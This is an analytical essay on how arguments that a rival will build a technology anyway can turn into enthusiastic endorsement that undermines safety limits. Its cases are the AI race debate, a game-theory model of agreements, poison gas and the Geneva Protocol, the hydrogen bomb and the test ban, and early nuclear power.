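# How arguments from competitive necessity turn into enthusiastic endorsement of risky technology

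## What is the argument from competitive necessity, and what counts as a turn to endorsement?

The argument from competitive necessity is the claim that one must build or adopt a technology because a rival will do so anyway and would gain by it. Governments make this argument about weapons and companies make it about products, often while saying they would prefer that nobody had the technology. Some later endorse the technology, meaning that they praise it as good in itself and worth building even without a rival. A turn to endorsement is this change from reluctant argument to praise in a single person, organisation or government.

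People have long suspected that tolerating something bad can lead to endorsing it. Mattox (2020), in *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*, opens a chapter on the First World War with Alexander Pope's lines about vice, which we "first endure, then pity, then embrace", and finds no more striking wartime example than gas. Mattox adds that both sides embraced gas with distaste, so "embrace" may not mean endorsement here, since an army can use a weapon freely and still think it vile.

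So the turn is a hypothesis. It matters mainly because it might affect safety limits, meaning any rule, pledge, treaty or pause that restricts a technology to reduce its risk.

### The premises

Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. A rival will build the technology.
2. It is worse for the rival to have it alone than for both sides to have it.
3. Abstaining changes nothing about what the rival does.

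The argument's conclusion is that one should build the technology, and it doesn't follow that the technology is good. Someone who accepts all three premises can consistently wish that nobody had it, and should welcome a reliable way to ensure that nobody does.

A recent example comes from the debate over superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all economically relevant work. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, called for a ban on developing it until there is scientific consensus that this can be done safely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied by pointing to the Chinese company Alibaba's superintelligence plans and warning that a moratorium by one side would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

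*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out a fuller version of the argument, applied to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Advocates of the argument assume that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first can dominate everyone else, that national security therefore depends on who controls it first, and that some other actor is racing to build it or is likely to.

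The weakest of the three premises is usually that abstaining changes nothing. A rival may be building largely because it sees you building, in which case acting on the forecast that it will build helps make the forecast true. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who press this point, take no position on what a state should do if it were certain that its opponent would race regardless, because they think no state ever has that certainty. In 2025 they saw little government investment in frontier AI and a good deal of talent still moving between countries, and concluded that no AGI race was yet under way, so declaring one could start it.

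The premise about the rival's sole possession has a different problem, which is that it can also be a reason not to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that if superintelligence could overpower the militaries of superpowers, then losing control of it would threaten the state that built it, so rushing becomes more dangerous as the technology becomes more decisive. People can recognize this danger and still build. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

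### "If I don't, someone else will"

Individuals also make the argument, in a form philosophers call replaceability. Its classic treatment is a 1975 essay by the Oxford philosopher Jonathan Glover, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". In the essay's authorised Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the leading example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but correctly adds that someone else will do the work otherwise.

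Replaceability is a weaker claim than competitive necessity. The scientist claims only that the outcome will be the same either way. A government that invokes a rival claims that abstaining would make the outcome worse, because the wrong party would end up with the weapon. Employees of a company that considers itself the responsible one can make both arguments at once.

Glover finds the scientist's excuse troubling because it would also excuse a hired killer, since someone else will always take the job. Yet the excuse is hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences because, as Kagan (2011) writes in *Do I Make a Difference?*, consequentialism condemns an act only when the act makes a difference. Asking "what if everyone did that?" does not solve this problem. A state in a nuclear standoff that reasoned this way, ignoring how other states would respond, might conclude that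 it should disarm, and it might be destroyed if it alone did so.

Glover himself answers the argument by counting side-effects. Taking the weapons job makes such work a little more respectable among colleagues who know the scientist, and refusing on principle makes it a little less so. Refusal also leaves the scientist free to do something useful, and to campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Some side-effects are spirals, in which the number of people already doing something influences how many do it next, so one defection or refusal can lead to others.

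The side-effect most relevant to the turn to endorsement is the one on the scientist, who may take the job for elaborate reasons while still thinking the research should not exist. Glover doubts that a person can easily keep these attitudes separate, and expects bouts of self-disgust that going over the reasons again will not fully dispel. Glover treats this strain as a harm and a danger to self-respect. It also gives the scientist a motive to decide that the work was good all along. This would be rationalisation, which means revising one's judgement of a thing to fit what one has done or cannot avoid. Glover offers no experimental evidence on whether people actually do this.

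Glover also doesn't think that side-effects always outweigh the reasons for taking the job. A scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospects might be right to take it. Some readers will want to fall back on what Glover calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist: let the lie come into the world, but not through me. Glover admires people who live by it but suspects that it can give too much weight to avoiding wrongdoing oneself, at other people's expense.

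People in the AI field were having the same argument in late 2026. The essayist Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, attacks the view that safety-minded companies must stop unilaterally and raise awareness even if the race goes on without them. Alexander would prefer a global pause, but failing that wants such companies to hold a lead they can use for safety research at the last moment. Shaya Zarkesh, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, took nearly the opposite position in an open letter on December 1. According to Faisal (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*, Zarkesh argues that the company's belief that it must lead, because only it will take the right precautions, has sped up the race and made cooperation between labs harder, which is Glover's point about side-effects applied to a company.

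### What liking the technology does to an agreement

Take two rivals, A and B, each deciding whether to build. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the following payoffs to show the AGI race as its advocates see it, and warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order. If B abstains, A gets 4 by building and 3 by abstaining. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 0 by abstaining. In this prisoner's dilemma, A builds whatever B does, B reasons the same way, and both end with 2 when they could have had 3 by both abstaining.

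Each player would gain 1 from an agreement to hold back, provided they could check on each other and penalize cheating. A player who cheats while the other complies gets 4 instead of 3, so any penalty above 1 would remove the temptation if it were sure to be imposed.

Suppose A comes to value building for its own sake, perhaps out of scientific pride or a conviction that the technology will do great good. This adds an amount v to A's payoff whenever A builds. A now gets 4 + v from building alone and 2 + v from building alongside B. A's payoffs from holding back stay the same.

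Once v exceeds 1, A prefers both sides building (2 + v) to both holding back (3), and no longer wants the agreement. The political scientist Kenneth Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, calls this situation Deadlock. If even one side prefers mutual building to mutual restraint, coordination cannot benefit both. A may keep building as before, perhaps still citing B as the reason, so the difference shows only when somebody offers a treaty.

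Smaller amounts of enthusiasm also weaken the agreement. A's gain from it shrinks from 1 to 1 − v, while the penalty needed to deter A from cheating grows from 1 to 1 + v. With v at 0.5, the gain falls to 0.5 and the penalty rises to 1.5. Imperfect inspection raises the required penalty further. If inspectors catch cheats only half the time, it has to be 2 for a reluctant player and 3 for a player with v at 0.5.

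Repeated dealings can replace a formal penalty, because a player who cheats now risks losing cooperation later. Oye emphasizes this, but notes that it works only where states can detect each other's breaches. Suppose that B responds to a single breach by building in every later year. A will then keep the agreement only if A values a payoff next year at least (1 + v)/2 times as much as the same payoff this year. That fraction is a half for a reluctant player (v = 0) and three quarters when v is 0.5. When v is 1, the fraction is one, which requires more than ordinary patience.

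The same sum can run below zero, for a player who actively dislikes building:

| A's value for building, v | What A does | Safety limit that A will keep |
|---|---|---|
| Below −2 | Holds back whatever B does | A unilateral limit, kept whatever rivals do |
| Between −2 and −1 | Holds back if confident that B will | A conditional limit, with verification but no penalty |
| Between −1 and 1 | Builds unless deterred, but wants the agreement | A conditional limit, with verification and a penalty above 1 + v |
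| Above 1 | Builds, and prefers that both build | None, unless B offers something in exchange |

A conditional limit is one that an actor accepts only if its rivals verifiably accept it too. The exception in the bottom row is narrow. B gains 1 from mutual restraint and could give up part of that gain to persuade A to agree, for instance by conceding on another issue, but once v exceeds 2, A would require more than B gains from restraint.

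These thresholds depend on the chosen numbers, but the direction of the effect does not. A less alarming game can even be more fragile. After arguing that victory is less decisive than racers suppose, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for building alone to 3 and for building together to 1. Racing is then no longer always the better choice, because a player gains nothing by building if the rival holds back. Adding any positive v restores the temptation to build.

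Changes in perceived danger can have the same effect as changes in v. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on how bad each state believes a loss of control would be, compared with the value of a safe win. When both think it bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. At somewhat lower estimates, they may face a problem of trust, in which each would pause if it were sure the other would too. At still lower estimates, they race. A government that has grown fond of a technology could therefore lose interest in limits because it has come to think the danger is smaller, even if it never says that it likes building the technology.

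Race framing describes a technology as a contest that one side must win. This makes coming first seem more valuable, and in this model a larger advantage for the winner leaves less room for a stable pause.

### What would count as evidence

A case needs three things before it can bear on the hypothesis:

1. a dated statement in which the actor justifies the technology by a rival, with some sign of reluctance;
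2. a later statement by the same actor that the technology is good in itself;
3. a safety limit that the actor then faced, and a record of what it did.

The later statement counts as endorsement only if it would still make sense without the rival. A promise to cure disease meets this test, but "We must win this race" does not, however fervent the speaker. In practice, the two kinds of argument are mixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list the welfare benefits of AGI alongside the fear of China among the standard arguments for racing, so the turn to endorsement is often a shift in emphasis from the rival to the benefits.

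Refusing a unilateral limit is almost no evidence of enthusiasm, because in the example above even the most reluctant builder refuses to stop alone and get 0. The response to an offer of mutual, verifiable restraint is much better evidence, since a reluctant builder should want such a deal and an enthusiast may not. A builder can still refuse because of honest doubts about inspection, so the best evidence is a refusal that persists after those doubts have been resolved, or a programme that continues after the rival has dropped out.

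Even in a case with all three parts, people may have been enthusiastic about the technology first and cited the rival later as the respectable reason. Oye relays similar advice about conflict, which is to suspect that the parties had no common interest before asking why they failed to realise one. The best check is private letters and minutes from before the rival appeared, which can disprove a case that the public record seems to support fully.

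Another possibility is that the actor learned something. It would be unfair to accuse people of rationalisation for changing their minds after a technology they feared worked well. But if they are learning, their views should change only after they see results, and should reverse if the results are bad. Learning is also slow when the feared event is rare. A technology with a 5% chance of disaster each year has about a 60% chance of going ten years without one, so a decade without disaster is weak grounds for much enthusiasm.

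What builders say may also be meant to persuade, and so reveal little about what they believe. Praising a technology attracts money and recruits, while expressing reluctance makes a builder harder to blame, because it seems to have had no choice. In September 2026, when leading AI companies were warning about their own products, ABC News asked what they stood to gain, in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the leaders issuing the warnings had said the same before they had companies. Comparing what people said before and after they had something to sell is the right way to test their sincerity. The comparison supports the sincerity of the warnings, but it doesn't show whether the same leaders' enthusiasm has grown since.

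The last alternative is a selection effect, a change in a group's average view caused by who joins and who leaves. If doubters resign and enthusiasts join, an organisation's statements can shift from reluctance to praise without anyone changing their mind. So for a government or a company, "the same actor" has to mean named people wherever records identify them.

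## Did poison gas and the hydrogen bomb move from reluctant copying to praise?

Governments adopted poison gas and the hydrogen bomb while saying that a rival had left them little choice, and defenders later praised both weapons on moral grounds. The defenders then used that praise to argue against safety limits, namely the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical weapons in war, and the nuclear test ban that President Eisenhower was trying to negotiate in 1957. Both cases fit the hypothesis fairly well at the level of countries, but much worse at the level of individuals.

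### Poison gas

German troops released chlorine at Ypres, in Belgium, on 22 April 1915. Allied leaders condemned the attack and pointed to Germany's 1899 promise not to use asphyxiating gases, according to the documentary archive Alexander Street. The magazine Distillations reports that the Germans argued the promise covered gas shells but not canisters. Within a month Lord Kitchener, the British war secretary, told the House of Lords that British troops needed similar methods for their protection, and on 25 September the British released chlorine at Loos. Sir Charles Fergusson, a corps commander, also argued from competitive necessity. He called gas a cowardly form of warfare but thought the army could not refuse to copy the enemy if it could win no other way.

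The United States entered the war in 1917 and adopted both poison gas and the argument for using it. At a rally in June 1918, Ohio governor James Cox denounced Germany's use of gas as shameful. History News Network's *Why Are Chemical Weapons So Bad?* points out that such rhetoric condemned gas as barbaric while justifying its use against Germans. The historian Hugh Slotten, in "Humane Chemistry or Scientific Barbarism?" (1990), found the New York Times arguing that Germany's use of gas had forced everyone else to use it. By the Armistice, the US Army's Edgewood Arsenal was making 30 tons of mustard gas a day.

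After the war, the army's new Chemical Warfare Service had no enemy left to copy and needed another reason to exist. Faith (2010) notes that the army's chief of staff, Peyton March, was one of the most outspoken opponents of using gas again. Amos Fries, who had run the gas service in France and led the Chemical Warfare Service through most of the 1920s, responded with a publicity campaign. Fries maintained in 1919 that gas was not horrible, and the campaign presented it as a legitimate and even humane way to fight. A sceptical article of the time, reprinted by Alexander Street, supposed that this would surprise thousands of American soldiers. Fries also advertised insecticides and perfumes that had come out of the research, and claimed to be running a "Chemical Peace Service".

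The claim that gas was humane rested on casualty figures. British army statistics, widely cited then and contested since, put deaths at 3% of gas casualties and 40% of casualties from other weapons. By these figures, a soldier who was going to be hit by something was more likely to survive gas, but adding gas to a war can still increase deaths. If shells cause 100 casualties, of whom 40 die, and gas causes 200 more, of whom 6 die, the death rate falls from 40% to about 15% while the number of dead rises from 40 to 46. Gas saves lives only if it replaces shells or shortens the war. Gas masks also helped keep the death rate low, and civilians in a bombed city might not have them. Little was known in the 1920s about lasting injuries from gas.

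J. B. S. Haldane, a British biologist, thought gas would shorten wars and said so in *Callinicus*, his 1925 defence of chemical warfare. He had been wounded by a shell and had breathed gas in experiments, and he considered the wound far worse. No gas service paid his salary, which makes him a better witness than Fries, whose budget depended on the case for gas.

The Geneva Protocol was a mild restriction. It banned the use of gas but allowed countries to make and store it, had no inspectors, and worked in practice as a promise not to use gas first. Anyone who wanted gas only because an enemy might use it should have found that promise easy to make. The US Senate had approved a similar ban in 1922 by 72 votes to none, but the treaty containing it never took effect because France refused to ratify it.

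The Protocol met more opposition in 1926. The American Chemical Society, which had at least 500 members who had served in the wartime gas service, lobbied every senator, arguing that gas was effective and less cruel than the alternatives. A dozen veterans' organisations sent petitions. In the debate that December, Senator David Reed, a former artillery officer, imagined a war with a Central American country and asked whether it would not be "more merciful" to disable its soldiers with gas than to blow them up. Reed's imagined enemy has no gas, so his argument no longer depends on a rival and counts as endorsement by the standard set earlier. The State Department withdrew the Protocol without a vote, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975.

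Lobbying, rather than a change of heart, explains most of the shift in the four years between those Senate debates. In 1922 the Senate voted seven weeks after the signing. By the 1926 debate, opponents had had almost eighteen months to organise, the administration had done little to help its own treaty, and most senators said nothing. James Wadsworth, who led the opposition in 1926, had also been the only senator to speak against the ban in 1922. On the other side, General Pershing, whose army had fired gas shells in 1918, wanted chemical warfare abolished as "abhorrent to civilisation". Fries praised gas and resisted a limit on it, but there is no sign that he had earlier regretted it.

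The argument that gas was humane also predated the German attack. John Doughty, a New York schoolteacher, proposed chlorine shells to the War Department during the American Civil War and predicted that they would reduce bloodshed. At the Hague conference of 1899, the American delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, cast the only vote against banning gas shells. According to a history at the Combined Arms Research Library, Mahan thought it illogical to be "tender about asphyxiating men" when everyone accepted sinking ships with men aboard. Fries did not have to invent a justification after the fact, because this one had existed for half a century.

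### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

The record of what individuals thought is fuller for the hydrogen bomb than for poison gas. An ordinary atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms (fission). A hydrogen bomb, then known as the "super", uses an atomic bomb to heat a form of hydrogen until its atoms fuse. More hydrogen makes a bigger explosion, with no obvious upper limit.

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to respond with a hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the wartime atomic bomb, met at the end of October. None of the eight members present supported an all-out effort. Six wanted an unqualified commitment never to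 build the weapon, since it might become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted the American promise to depend on the Soviet response. They thought that existing instruments would probably detect any test that broke such a pledge, even without inspectors.

The majority answered the argument from competitive necessity by denying that it would be much worse if only the Soviets had the super. They argued that building an American super would not deter the Soviets from building their own, and that if the Soviets ever used one, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective for reprisal as an American super. They still supported atomic weapons, and the same report recommended more atomic bombs for battlefield use and raised the question of whether the country was making enough bomb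 material.

The Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949) records a split among its five commissioners. David Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised President Truman against building the hydrogen bomb. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controlling all weapons of mass destruction, and to build the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. Dean gave the clearest statement of reluctance in the case, arguing that the United States should tell the Soviets it did not want to make such a weapon, but that renouncing it would give them a potential monopoly.

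Truman seems to have had little doubt, though History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* quotes him complaining of being "blitzed into the thing by the military establishment". By the usual account, he asked his advisers whether the Soviets could build the bomb, was told they could, and decided to go ahead. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) promised on 31 January to continue the work "until a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy is achieved". The New York Review of Books notes that he announced this quietly and that a secret order for an all-out effort followed in March. He did not praise the bomb in any of this, and on paper at least, he would have accepted a conditional limit.

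Nobody tried the secret approach that Dean and Strauss had suggested, so no one can say how Moscow would have responded. Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later a dissident, thought that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or for weakness. If Sakharov was right, Truman's forecast about the Soviet Union was too.

Oppenheimer's own opposition softened because the design improved, which had little to do with the Soviets. The 1949 design might never have worked. In 1951 Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found one that clearly would. Oppenheimer told a security hearing in 1954 that it was so "technically sweet" that there was no arguing with it, and that the remaining questions were about what to do with the bomb once the country had it. He was admiring the design, and did not say that the world was better with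 the weapon in it. But the advisers had opposed the hydrogen bomb partly because it might be a genocidal weapon, and the new design made that more likely. His testimony shows how technical success can lead people to drop an objection that no one has answered.

### Clean bombs and the test ban

The moral case for testing hydrogen bombs developed in response to public fear of radioactive fallout. Much of a large bomb's fallout came from uranium around the fusion fuel, which split when neutrons struck it. Replacing the uranium with another material greatly reduced the fallout but also made the explosion much weaker. In July 1956, after a series of tests in the Pacific, Strauss, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, announced progress towards weapons of this kind, which the press called clean bombs. Eisenhower returned to the subject during that autumn's election campaign, in a statement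 archived by The American Presidency Project, and credited continued testing with "two important beneficial results".

Hewlett and Holl, in *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, describe how a limit on nuclear tests came within reach in 1957. On 25 May Eisenhower approved a plan to suspend tests for twelve months and resume them if the two sides had not agreed on inspection by then. Four days later the Commission announced further progress on clean bombs. On 14 June the Soviet negotiator in London proposed a halt of two or three years, with inspection posts on Soviet soil, a concession Moscow had never made before. Eisenhower told reporters on 19 June that a temporary suspension would leave him "perfectly delighted".

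The next day Teller, Berkeley Radiation Laboratory director Ernest Lawrence, and Mark Mills of the weapons laboratory at Livermore appeared before a congressional subcommittee. A senator had invited them after visiting Livermore at the end of May, so the hearing was not a reply to the Soviet offer. Lawrence warned that without further tests the country might have to use weapons that would kill 50 million people unnecessarily. Teller compared existing bombs to poison gas, which drifts onto friend and foe, and described ways the Soviets could hide underground tests. The Commission had learned of one of these methods only the day before. The alarmed committee got the scientists an appointment with the president.

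They met Eisenhower for forty minutes on 24 June, with Strauss present. Lawrence said that failing to develop clean weapons could be a "crime against humanity". Teller explained how nuclear explosions could serve peaceful purposes. Eisenhower agreed that nobody could oppose such a programme but said that the United States could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms". As they were leaving, he suggested that America might want the Soviets to have clean bombs too, and might even share the technique. The scientists were dumbfounded and objected that the weapons contained advances the United States would not want to give away.

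Eisenhower's remark, whether or not he meant it seriously, is a good test of the humanitarian argument. Anyone who wanted clean bombs to spare civilians should have wanted both sides to have them, since Soviet bombs would fall on American cities. The scientists had a fair reply, because the design secrets would also have helped the Soviets in other ways. But Teller had also told Congress that clean weapons would give the United States an enormous advantage in a limited war. He was offering both a humane benefit and a military lead over a rival, whereas Senator Reed's argument no longer involved a rival.

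After the meeting, Eisenhower complained to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that Strauss and his friends made it "look like a crime to ban tests", and told the press that an "absolutely clean bomb" was four or five years away. Hewlett and Holl conclude that the visitors shook Eisenhower's commitment to a ban for a time, but he did not give it up.

### Did the scientists have good grounds?

The best defence of the three scientists is that they had new evidence. In 1949 the advisory committee wanted the public told that the super had "no known or foreseen nonmilitary applications", and the Commission agreed that none was apparent. But no one had a workable design yet. By 1957 designers had tested several and measured their fallout. The claimed cut in fallout of about 95%, reported in a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, was based on test explosions. The inspection problem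 was also real. Hewlett and Holl think the three were as sincere in their moral purpose as the leading opponents of testing.

Even a hydrogen bomb designed to reduce fallout could still produce a lot of it, however. Eisenhower learned in 1952 that the first full-scale hydrogen device had exploded with about 500 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. A bomb of that size that drew only 5% of its energy from fission would still produce as much fission debris as 25 Hiroshima bombs. Its neutrons would also make the surrounding soil, air and water radioactive.

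Herbert York, then Livermore's director, had already calculated that a clean bomb would weigh three to five times as much as a standard one, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, by the historian Gregg Herken. The clean devices prepared for the 1958 tests weighed six and more than eight tons, far too much for the missiles being planned at the time. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, had warned that cleaner bombs would be weaker, but Strauss ignored him. Meanwhile Livermore was working on a lightweight missile warhead whose power came with dramatically more fallout. In the spring of 1958 Teller, who now ran Livermore, worried that a test ban might come before the laboratory could try out its new submarine warhead. After Mills died that April, Teller asked his widow to write to Eisenhower in favour of completing the tests.

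The scientists had reasonable grounds for believing in clean bombs, but weak grounds for making them the main argument against a test ban. If they had been learning only from results, York's figures should have cooled their enthusiasm. Instead, they kept promising bombs with almost no fallout while the laboratory put much of its effort into a dirtier one. Bromley Smith, a White House aide who found their warnings about inspection persuasive, wondered at the time whether they had "an unconscious desire to reduce the horror" of weapons they had largely created. His guess that they were rationalising may be right, but a laboratory that feared for its budget and its best staff would also have had reason to talk about clean bombs.

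### Project Plowshare

The peaceful uses Teller described to Eisenhower became Project Plowshare, which the Atomic Energy Commission set up in 1957. The main idea was to excavate with buried nuclear charges. A charge at the right depth throws out the earth above it and leaves a crater, and a row of charges leaves a channel. Planners proposed a harbour at Cape Thompson in Alaska and a new canal across Central America. Herken records that Teller and Strauss had earlier talked of blasting a gap in the mountains around Los Angeles to let the smog out.

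Plowshare meets the criterion for endorsement better than clean bombs do, because a harbour dug with nuclear explosives would be useful even without a Soviet rival. It was also harder to reconcile with a test ban, because digging required very clean explosives, and developing those required tests. Eisenhower was struck by the irony that the most promising peaceful uses of the atom now seemed to depend on more weapon development.

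Treaty negotiators also faced the problem that a device for digging a canal is physically a bomb. A country could improve its weapons under cover of an exemption for peaceful explosions, but without an exemption the peaceful programme would have to stop. American officials were already struggling with a similar problem in 1960. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records them discussing how to prevent weapon designers from benefiting from nuclear explosions in a research programme meant to improve the detection of secret tests.

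The 1963 treaty between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. American negotiators gave up an exemption for peaceful explosions to get it. The treaty also banned underground explosions whose debris crossed a border, which was a serious obstacle for canal builders. The 1974 agreement between Washington and Moscow to limit the size of underground tests left out peaceful explosions, which were covered by a separate treaty two years later. India described its first nuclear test, in May 1974, as a peaceful explosion. The American programme for peaceful explosions never dug a harbour or a canal, though it carried out 27 tests between 1961 and 1973, including one that left a crater about 390 metres wide in the Nevada desert.

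### Who actually changed their minds?

None of the main figures in the hydrogen bomb case clearly went from reluctance to praise and then resisted a limit.

| | In or before 1952 | Later praise | Response to a test ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean | Wanted talks with Moscow first | None recorded | Left office in 1953 |
| Strauss | Joined Dean's proposal, but was already keen | Clean bombs | Opposed it without prior inspection |
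| Teller | Keen since the early 1940s | Clean bombs and peaceful explosions | Opposed it |
| Lawrence | Keen in 1949 | Clean bombs | Opposed it in 1957, then helped negotiate |
| Eisenhower | Troubled by the bomb's power | Clean bombs | Sought it, and suspended tests in 1958 |
| Rabi | Called the bomb evil | None recorded | Supported it |

Strauss comes closest to having moved from reluctance to praise. In November 1949 he supported approaching the Soviets before building the hydrogen bomb, and eight years later he was leading the resistance to a halt in testing. But he had already called for an intensive effort to build the bomb in a memorandum of October 1949, before the advisory committee met, so it is doubtful that he was ever reluctant. His demand for inspection before any halt was also a respectable position, because the Soviet offer of June 1957 had not settled what inspectors could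 detect.

Teller's private letters show that he did not start from the argument from competitive necessity. On 31 October 1945, almost four years before the first Soviet bomb, he wrote to Fermi that if the hydrogen bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and that people could only delay it by some years. This is a form of the replaceability argument, and Teller had been fascinated by the weapon since the early 1940s. His reasons for supporting it changed over the next decade. He did propose one limit in July 1958, when he and the commissioner Willard Libby suggested either capping each superpower's yearly fallout or banning fallout beyond the test sites altogether, in a message kept by the State Department (1958). Both plans would have let the laboratories keep testing. The 1963 treaty came close to the stricter plan, and Teller testified against it.

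Eisenhower's praise was real but did little to weaken his wish for a limit. In November 1952, on hearing of the first hydrogen explosion, the president-elect saw no need "to build enough destructive power to destroy everything". He later praised clean bombs too warmly, but still suspended testing at the end of October 1958. In terms of the payoff table in the previous section, Eisenhower may have come to value building a little more, but he did not value it enough to stop wanting an agreement.

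Most of the shift between 1949 and 1957 came from a change in who was advising the president. Truman heard from eight scientists who opposed an all-out effort and from a Commission that was divided. Strauss became chairman of that Commission in 1953, and the next year it revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance. The scientists who visited the president in June 1957 had wanted the bomb all along. Lilienthal read about their visit in the newspapers and found the irony "so grotesque" that it was "rather charming". The same men who had once believed a bomb "big as all hell" would save the country were now promoting small, clean ones, much like the battlefield weapons Oppenheimer had favoured.

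Eisenhower's circle of advisers changed again after the Soviet Union launched its Sputnik satellites in the autumn of 1957. He brought in James Killian as a full-time science adviser and listened more to Rabi. Both favoured a test ban, partly to preserve an American technical lead that the Soviets would otherwise close.

In 1957 Lawrence told the president that stopping nuclear tests could be a crime. In the summer of 1958 he went to Geneva as one of the American experts who were to work out with Soviet scientists how to detect secret tests. The physicist Hans Bethe, who supported a test ban, recalled that Lawrence "surprised us" by being willing to accept one. Lawrence fell ill during the talks and died that August.

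## Did nuclear power follow the pattern, and what happened to reactor safety?

Nuclear power fits the pattern only loosely. The United States had justified its nuclear weapons by rivalry with Germany and then the Soviet Union, and some of the people responsible for those weapons later praised nuclear power as a source of cheap electricity. But reactors for electricity were a different product from weapons, and people had hoped for atomic power long before anyone built a bomb. Officials began arguing that the civilian programme was a competitive necessity only late in its development, when they wanted to speed up a technology they already liked.

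The damage to safety limits is easier to see. For twenty years the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors, and its leaders tended to settle doubts in favour of building.

### Hopes older than the bomb

Frederick Soddy, a British chemist who helped discover how radioactive elements change into one another, said in lectures in 1908 that releasing the energy inside atoms might let people thaw the poles and make deserts bloom. H. G. Wells borrowed the idea for *The World Set Free* (1914), a novel in which atomic engines transform industry and "atomic bombs" destroy cities. The historian Spencer Weart argued in *Nuclear Fear* (1988) that such images shaped attitudes to nuclear energy before anyone could produce it, and that many of them were adapted from much older stories about alchemy and the end of the world.

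Soddy and Wells were optimistic about atomic energy before the bomb existed, so they cannot have been rationalising it. This is a serious objection to the claim that enthusiasm for peaceful nuclear power grew out of arguments that the bomb was necessary. But their earlier optimism doesn't explain why officials took up the same hope so eagerly after 1945, when the experts closest to the technology were discouraging.

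In 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, asked a committee under Richard Tolman of the California Institute of Technology how atomic energy might be used after the war. *A Demonstration At Shippingport* (American Heritage, 2024) recounts that the committee favoured nuclear engines for warships but thought that reactors built only for commercial power did "not appear economically sound". Such reactors would also burn material that could go into bombs.

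*Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), the official history of early nuclear regulation, quotes a Newsweek report on the possibility of home power plants and tiny atomic generators wired into clothing. But the Atomic Energy Commission's own officials expected large-scale nuclear power only in the distant future, and its chairman, David Lilienthal, told Detroit businessmen so in October 1947.

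He may have been less frank at other times. According to Energy from Thorium's *History*, that July Oppenheimer proposed that the Commission publish "a realistic evaluation of atomic power" to lower expectations. It says Lilienthal held back because he feared helping people who wanted to return atomic energy to the military. The account gives no references and may be biased, since it was written by advocates of a rival type of reactor. If it is right, the civilian agency had a reason not to lower the public's hopes two years before the first Soviet bomb.

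### A wish to redeem the bomb

Lilienthal left the Commission in February 1950, soon after Truman overruled him on the hydrogen bomb. The Harvard Crimson's *Lilienthal Calls for Optimism, Hits Fear in Speech on Atomic Energy* reports that in a Boston speech shortly afterwards, he wanted "no part in the Cult of Doom" and called atomic energy one of the greatest advances in the search for knowledge. He also called the belief in security through bigger bombs "a mountainous error". His enthusiasm was for the peaceful atom as an alternative to the arms race, not for a weapon he had once accepted reluctantly.

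Lilienthal (1963) later concluded in *Change, Hope and the Bomb* that the usual view of the atom's place in the modern world had been mainly wrong. He blamed a belief, which he had shared and tried to spread, that a discovery behind so terrible a weapon must have some great peaceful use.

This is the best direct evidence of rationalisation in the nuclear case, because Lilienthal was a leading enthusiast and is admitting his own error. But it is a recollection, published thirteen years after he left office, when he wanted to break up much of his old agency. His rationalisation was also unusual in that he had decided something good must come of the bomb, rather than that the bomb itself was good. That belief made him too ready to believe in cheap power.

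President Eisenhower had a similar wish. His advisers spent months on drafts about the horrors of nuclear war, but he found them too negative. In his speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, he spoke of atomic warfare in a language he "would have preferred never to use" (Science History Institute, *Atoms for Peace*). He then proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their bomb material to an international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful purposes.

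The proposal was partly propaganda. Mazuzan and Walker note that Eisenhower privately recognised that it would favour the United States, which had the larger stockpile and could more easily give some away. They also think he sincerely wanted to turn the atom to constructive ends. *Notes on Atoms for Peace and War* (Touran, 2019), a reactor engineer's summary of Hewlett and Holl's official history, describes him as driven by a moral need to find some redeeming value in the weapons' engineering success.

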